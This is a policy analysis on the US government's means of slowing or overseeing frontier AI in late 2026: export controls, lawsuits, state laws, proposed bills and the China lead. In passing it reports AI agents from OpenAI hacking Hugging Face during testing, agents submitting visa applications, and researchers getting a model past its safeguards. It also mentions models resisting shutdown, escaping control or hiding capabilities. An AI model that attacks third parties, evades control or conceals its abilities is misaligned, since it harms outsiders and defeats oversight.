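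The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, a period that ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the Force's creation on 4 October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force had adopted its charter by mid-October. The charter calls for addressing threats from AI while avoiding overregulation, and Clayton has rejected a pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI.

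Clayton is more willing to require disclosure. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says that developers are responsible when their products hack websites, and according to the article, the Force is considering mandatory incident reports. He cites Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. A reporting rule could have alerted officials sooner, but it would not have given them control over the tests.

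On 3 December, the Force met the signatories and set the Accord's first deadlines. Each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which describes the deadlines as official and the Accord as nonbinding.

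The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but there is no penalty for missing one. Companies may also be able to meet the auditor deadline with people they already work with. ITPro reports that OpenAI already counts its pilot with four outside groups towards the Accord. The pilot could satisfy a loose reading of the text, but it is narrower than the audit many people would expect.

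### What happens before a model's release

Official review before release is also voluntary. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety information with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order that sets up a voluntary prerelease review for "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals.

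No statute gives the executive branch a general power to license AI models, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as something close to approval. The remark is made in passing, in a discussion of a bill that would require a licence for release. The best support for it is what happened to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the June order.

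Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with a restricted version called Mythos 5. In the weeks before, the US government had joined outside testers in trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a specific company that it needs a licence for particular items. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on models and access to them unprecedented.

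Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the national security concern in detail. The company could not check every customer's citizenship at once, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to produce information useful for cyberattacks. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic argued that the researchers' method was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. David Sacks, then advising the White House, said the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused.

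Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Most customers lost access to the models for longer than the two weeks OpenAI paused training in August, and no company had chosen this stop.

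The letter showed that the government can take a model off the market within hours, even after officials have helped test it. A company planning a release therefore has good reason to accept a voluntary review and fix whatever worries officials. The threat of such a letter puts strong pressure on companies, but it lacks the published standards, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally provide. Officials could also use it inconsistently, because each letter applies to one company.

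The legal basis for the order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site. The site also reports that members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to demand the order's legal and technical grounds. A company could struggle to get a court to review those grounds, because the Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions. Wilful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years, which are much harder for an executive to dismiss than a fine on the company.

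Export controls are a poor tool for slowing development. They restrict who may receive a model but do not stop a company from training one, and a developer that could verify its users' citizenship could keep serving Americans. A licence requirement would still disrupt any laboratory with many foreign researchers, who could not use the model without permission. That could slow research considerably, but the size of the slowdown would depend on who works at the company rather than on how dangerous the research is.

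### California's case against OpenAI

A state can also use older laws to ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests, which he says created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that since the attack it has worked openly to address misaligned behaviour.

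The case concerns testing inside a company, which most rules on release don't cover. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The changes would include monitoring and secure testing environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). A judge who agreed could forbid some tests until OpenAI had secured them, and the company would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed.

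Bonta is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be only $200,000, but it could be far larger if a court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement about safety. The court order would probably affect development more than the money would, but it could take years to win, and Bonta would have to prove his claims about OpenAI's conduct. The reported claims would not prevent OpenAI from training quickly in a secure environment.

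Bonta also has an earlier agreement with OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it signed binding security commitments that included an internal committee to review each model. The state can insist that the committee exists and does its job, but OpenAI is still reviewing its own models.

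### Federal pressure on the states

The White House has opposed state rules even when they gave no one the power to stop a model. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, a bill that resembled SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill covered developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Some companies with popular chatbots would also have needed a plan to protect children, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

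On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and other objections may have contributed, so the bill's failure does not prove that the White House killed it. Despite opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5 percent of the vote.

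Congress could preempt state laws, but it had not done so by early December. Until it does, federal opposition can discourage a state from passing a new law, but developers are still bound by the laws other states have passed.

### What a developer that kept going would face

Suppose a leading American developer begins its next pretraining run in December 2026, has no new safety case, and refuses to delay.

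Before and during training, a developer mostly has to disclose information. California requires it to publish a framework and follow it, and it must notify the European Commission if the AI Act will cover the model. A careless developer can meet those duties and still train at full speed, unless its own framework requires it to stop. If it then uses the finished model to help build the next one, California receives a summary of its risk assessments but cannot forbid the work. If the developer had signed the Accord and monitored its training badly, the White House would have grounds to complain but could not impose a penalty under the Accord.

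Existing laws let authorities stop a model mainly once its developer offers it to others. The European Commission can have the model withdrawn from the EU market, but the developer would lose only its customers there and could still sell elsewhere. The Commerce Department can act much faster through export controls if it has a national security case and is willing to use them again. A state attorney general can ask a court to halt unsafe testing before the model is offered to others, though probably only after an incident has provided evidence.

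A developer would avoid nearly all of these powers if it had no customers in Europe, kept its model in-house, restricted it to American staff and secured its tests. It could still use the model to speed up its research.

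## Proposed laws that would let government block or slow a model

Several proposals before Congress in December 2026 would close some of the gaps in existing law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act after an incident. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. None of the five had become law by 4 December.

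| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft of 2 December) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of a dangerous model; growth in capability beyond set limits; dangerous models in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act (3 December) | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Release of any covered model that lacks approval |
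| FRONTIER Act (July, revised in November) | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with duties that rise with size | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year | Companies report incidents to the department | Operation of a covered system after an incident |
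| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Developers of the most advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Advanced development until rules exist; deployment without approval; superintelligence permanently |

### SAFE and the rate of capability growth

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes civil penalties but gives no amounts.

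The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim such as Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer, could seek compensation, so developers would have a financial reason to prevent such harm.

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. The bill would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI could make each developer set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or in the inputs it uses to develop frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

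Suppose a company's best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. After a year, the company's best model could complete 80-hour tasks. If CAISI limited the company to one doubling every eight months, the length would be about 28 hours. A company approaching the limit would have to postpone its next training run or train a smaller model.

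Such a limit depends on accurate measurement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had a wide margin of error, so a company that slightly exceeded its limit could plausibly deny it. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but a limit on them would miss faster progress that comes from AI's help with research. These problems make the power over human oversight important, because if people had to design or approve each important experiment, research could go no faster than they could work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

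SAFE would allow CAISI to set these limits but not require it to. It also has companies "specify" the bounds, so how strict the limits were would depend largely on whether CAISI rejected loose ones. CAISI is part of a department whose secretary serves the president, so an administration that opposed a slowdown could leave the power unused.

A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could improve the measurements by directing CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office describes it as a direct response to the July letter from AI company employees, which more than 1,300 people had signed by then. The bill concerns monitoring, but CAISI could hardly set a sensible limit on growth without such data.

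### Why MONITOR amounts to licensing

Under most product-safety rules, a company may sell its product until an official finds a reason to stop it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead work like a licence, requiring developers of advanced AI to get approval before releasing a model. If the regulator found the evidence unclear, or had not finished reading it, the model would stay off the market. If the regulator had only a power to block releases, the developer could usually go ahead in either case.

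Schiff's argument for binding rules resembles the two-developer game. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him saying the industry faces "too much of a collective action problem" to police itself. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls truly independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions. MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations for testing, while under SAFE the government would do its own.

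A licence for release would do less to restrict AI that helps build its successor, because a developer could train a model, use it for research and apply for approval only when it wanted to sell the model. MONITOR would therefore slow development mainly by delaying revenue, unless the regulator made earlier precautions a condition of approval.

In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have had to take part before deploying a model, hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and pay steep daily fines if they refused. The programme would have begun within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have had to cooperate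 with the tests before deployment, which is a weaker condition than having to win approval.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet introduced as a bill, that would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". The framework would also keep chartered companies out of search and social media, a restriction that has more to do with market power than with dangerous models.

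### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, lists the bill's main duties, including risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The largest developers would have the most duties.

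The government would license competing private organisations to verify that developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and it could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, argues that verifiers could update their methods faster than Congress could amend a law. But competition could lead developers to choose the most lenient verifier. The bill partly guards against this by requiring Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the companies they checked.

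*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, notes that three of the four events that count as a "critical safety incident" require no actual harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The analysis concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom supports the bill but makes much the same complaint, and asks for tools that officials could use before a catastrophe is imminent.

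Trahan revised the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Outsiders would learn more about how much research a company had handed to AI. But the bill still has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

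### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The department would have 90 days from enactment to issue its rules.

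Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a gap in the bill, which covers systems that a company offers to others and counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. The bill would also leave out much of the research use that worries Amodei.

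Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the lower fine would equal roughly 2 percent of its revenue and the higher one about 22 percent. A company that expected to lose its lead by complying might pay the lower fine and carry on, but it would find the higher one hard to ignore for long.

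### A pause followed by a ban

The bill from Sanders and Casar would stop the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity.

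The penalties are by far the harshest. A person could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could have to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". No plausible commercial gain would outweigh these penalties for an executive who expected the authorities to enforce them.

The ban's definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' announcement, which defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives a broader definition from a summary of the bill, which includes systems that match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor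 could argue that some existing models already meet the second definition, but few people would say they meet the first. The department would have to decide which tasks count and how to test a model that might hide what it can do.

Supporters could answer that the pause does not depend on agreeing on a definition of superintelligence, because it would begin with the most advanced systems generally. Casar also says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A ban on AI that develops new AI without people would apply before anyone had to decide whether the result was superintelligent.

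### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News summarise them.

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They disclose serious incidents.
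2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Officials can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable, under a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators receive access close to an employee's.
4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
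5. Officials can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

OpenAI's statement of the same day is based on two principles: there should be a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that OpenAI would raise the limit as safety techniques improved.

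| Principle | Closest proposal in Congress | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: risk assessments | SAFE | SAFE's tests come before internal use and release; Amodei also wants an assessment when training starts |
| Anthropic: tests with a power to block | SAFE and MONITOR | MONITOR's approval applies at release; Amodei would extend the power to training and internal use |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | SAFE | SAFE's evaluators would work for the government |
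| Anthropic: a wait before a model helps build the next | SAFE | CAISI could restrict automated research and would choose the method |
| Anthropic: capability tied to safety | SAFE | SAFE can limit the rate of growth; Amodei prefers thresholds |
| OpenAI: a limit relative to people | Sanders and Casar | Their limit is close to human ability and permanent |
| OpenAI: proof of safeguards at each threshold | MONITOR | MONITOR requires approval for each release, whether or not the model passes a threshold |

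SAFE includes most of Amodei's programme and in some respects goes further. He would keep existing civil liability, so a company that followed the rules would still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence. SAFE appears to make developers liable for a wider range of their models' unintended actions.

Amodei specifies the length of the wait but proposes no values for the capability thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency such as CAISI. He also leaves open how much better a model must be before the wait applies, and when the law should take effect. An agency may well be the right body to choose technical values, but the law's effect on the speed of development would depend almost entirely on those choices.

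OpenAI leaves the first limit, the enforcing body, the penalties and the date undecided. Its chief scientist has suggested perplexity scores that might mark the next stages, but the company has not proposed them as legal limits. OpenAI's plan depends on an agreement among laboratories. None of the five bills does, so any of them could put the plan's two principles into practice without the antitrust risk.

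Only six weeks earlier, Anthropic had asked Congress for much less. In October it privately circulated a draft bill based on a framework it had published in June. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if grave harm was foreseeable and imminent. Grave harm meant more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend the model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

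Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought Anthropic's draft bill was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. He thought its largest gaps were in the government's power to write rules and to order an emergency shutdown. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concludes that Anthropic was more afraid of officials enforcing rules against it than of their being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

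Anthropic had some reason for that fear. The administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to switch off two models in June. Bullock himself says limits on emergency powers can make sense for someone who doubts the executive branch will use them responsibly. Amodei probably mentions a clear procedure to address the same concern. Still, the proposal in the November essay would let officials stop training and internal use, which the company's draft made very difficult. Lawmakers will have to find out which of the two positions Anthropic's lobbyists support.

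### The eighteen-month wait

Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Some delay is unavoidable because a regulator needs time to hire evaluators, write standards and consult the companies. But AI has been improving so quickly that 18 months makes a large difference.

AI progress is often measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, given as the time a skilled person would need for them. In mid-2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold (2^4.5) in the 18 months between the president signing the law and most of it taking effect. If a model could complete a 16-hour task at the start of that period, its successors could complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by the end.

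The trend may not hold. Doubling took about seven months on average between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate the increase over 18 months would be about sixfold. METR, which developed the method, also considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The 23-fold figure therefore illustrates how much could change before the law applied and is not a forecast for late 2028.

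SAFE partly addresses this problem with emergency powers. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost as soon as the law passed, if a model posed what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". These orders could deal with a model that had already escaped its developer's control, but they would be less useful against a steady acceleration with no obvious crisis. In the first 18 months, the secretary would also have to rely largely on what companies and voluntary evaluators disclosed, because government testers would not yet be working inside the laboratories.

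Other proposals would start sooner. At a four-month doubling time, task length would grow about 1.7-fold during the 90 days that the Kill Switch Act allows for its rules. The Sanders and Casar bill would make companies wait while the new department wrote its rules, so a slow regulator would prolong the pause, whereas under SAFE it would prolong the period in which companies could train without binding standards. Congress could reduce this difference by phasing in SAFE's requirements, starting with incident reports and risk assessments.

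### The reversal on state law

The bills' sponsors also had to decide what would happen to state laws such as California's SB 53. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal "ceiling" stops states from setting stricter rules than Congress does, while a "floor" allows them to. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, a floor would replace California's usual 15-day limit but would let another state require them within 24 hours.

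The case for a ceiling is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, and fifty sets of audit rules could multiply its costs without making the model safer. Many lawmakers distrusted a ceiling even before this year's incidents. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025.

Obernolte and Trahan revived preemption on 4 June 2026 in a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could cover all three state laws on frontier developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that states would have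 kept their rules on how people use AI and their general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the preemption, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, still barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws. Zvi saw it as an attempt to pass preemption while Republicans still controlled Congress.

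By late November, federal proposals had moved toward preserving stronger state laws. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of her revised bill, which would displace only weaker state laws, and SAFE's sponsors described their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". Amodei asked for a federal floor eleven days later. Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift that SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling.

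The change matters more because SAFE would start slowly. A ceiling that took effect on the day of enactment could have suspended the state laws a year and a half before federal duties replaced them. But WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report from early December, says lawmakers still disagree about preemption, and Republicans could ask for it again in return for their votes.

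### Public opinion

A September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast". In a November exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

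Neither result measures support for a particular bill. A person may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity prices and still not want officials to approve each model. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres in one question. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres in the same elections, so many of the 56 percent may have been thinking about construction near their homes. Still, the polls suggest that a member of Congress would risk little by supporting some kind of restraint.

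### The votes and the president

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 when the new House meets in January 2027, and will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. If they stay united, Democrats could pass any of these bills in the House. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes.

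A veto would raise the requirement to two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to vote with them.

A moderate bill seems able to win four Republican senators, since Hawley has already sponsored mandatory testing and House Republicans have backed SAFE and the Kill Switch Act. Finding eleven who would oppose a president of their own party would be much harder. The Sanders and Casar bill is the least likely to pass, because it would also have to win over Democrats who want regulation without a ban. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

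Trump has given little indication that he would sign a bill to slow development. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general. He has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats could align their proposals with the White House's own legislative framework from March, which covers children, electricity prices and intellectual property. Trump could sign such a bill, but it might contain little about frontier models.

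Congress is slow even when its members agree. The Great American AI Act was split up because as many as eight House committees had a claim to some part of it. Incoming Democratic committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against a single select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when bills that have not passed expire and must be reintroduced.

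Even a law passed over a veto would rely on the administration that opposed it to carry it out. If Congress enacted SAFE in February 2027, Trump's Commerce Secretary would receive its emergency powers, and most of its other provisions would take effect in August 2028, five months before the next president's term begins.

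## Whether a slowdown would hand the lead to China

The bills in Congress and the companies' own pledges would slow American developers but leave Chinese ones free to continue. The objection to both is that Chinese developers would then catch up with American ones or overtake them. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

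Amodei accepts much of this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

A voluntary pause by one company puts less of the national lead at risk than a law does. If Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks, OpenAI, Google and Meta keep working, so the American frontier falls back only to the level of the best company still working. A law would slow them all at once. But Congress can also restrict chip sales and require every company to protect its models from theft, which no company can do for the whole country. Governments face a choice similar to the two-developer game, except that no authority can fine a country that continues.

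### How large the lead is

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's general capabilities index has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For 2026, Epoch AI found a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models. That isn't strictly a comparison between countries, but Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

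The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute measured only hacking ability and warns against applying the result to other abilities. A later British and American test put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about six months behind in hacking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

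The gap may have widened since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that put the gap for open-weight models at three to six months, and suggests that tighter limits on chips and copying could widen it to nine months.

Other measures make the race look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the scores of the best American and Chinese models. But a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain.

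The table subtracts the length of a complete stop from each estimate in months. The calculation assumes that American developers make no progress during the stop and that Chinese developers continue at their current pace.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months | US lead after six weeks | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | American and Chinese models, general ability | 7 | 5.6 | 4 | China 5 ahead |
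| Epoch AI, 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, general ability | 4 | 2.6 | 1 | China 8 ahead |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Closed and open-weight models, hacking only | 4–7 | 2.6–5.6 | 1–4 | China 5–8 ahead |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Possible gap if limits on chips and copying work | 9 | 7.6 | 6 | China 3 ahead |

A six-week stop would leave most of the lead intact under any of these estimates. A three-month stop would use up nearly all of it under the smallest estimates, and a year-long stop would use up all of it under every estimate. Slowing down would lose less time than stopping, since developers working at half speed for a year would lose only six months. Even so, a year's delay would use up a seven-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. This is a problem for Amodei, who thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk and says coordinated pacing could provide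 that time without giving up the American lead.

Whether an American slowdown would hand China the lead is partly a question of how to measure the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, separates how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. Most published estimates give the first figure, but the second would matter more if American developers stopped. Epoch AI's four-month gap for 2026 equals 8 points on its index, and it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the trailing models improved at that rate, they would need about seven months, rather than four, to reach the leader's present level.

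These estimates also date models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### What Chinese developers gain from American models

Chinese developers might not keep their present speed if American developers slowed down, because some of it comes from distilling American models. In distillation, a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that many companies do this with permission, often to make smaller versions of their own models. American developers object when competitors do it against their terms of service. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had identified more than 16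 million such interactions by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, through over 24,000 accounts.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A company a few months behind can also copy proven techniques, or buy the same training data after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes.

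If this is right, Chinese developers would have less to copy as they caught up with American developers who had stopped. Suppose this halved their speed. They would then need 14 months to close a seven-month gap, so American developers would still be slightly ahead after a one-year stop. The halving is only an illustration, but it shows how much the objection depends on Chinese progress being independent.

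Delaying releases could reduce the lead even less. If American laboratories kept training but held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, though Chinese models would come closer to the best American model on sale. On that reasoning, the MONITOR Act's release licence would put less of the lead at risk than SAFE's limits on capability growth.

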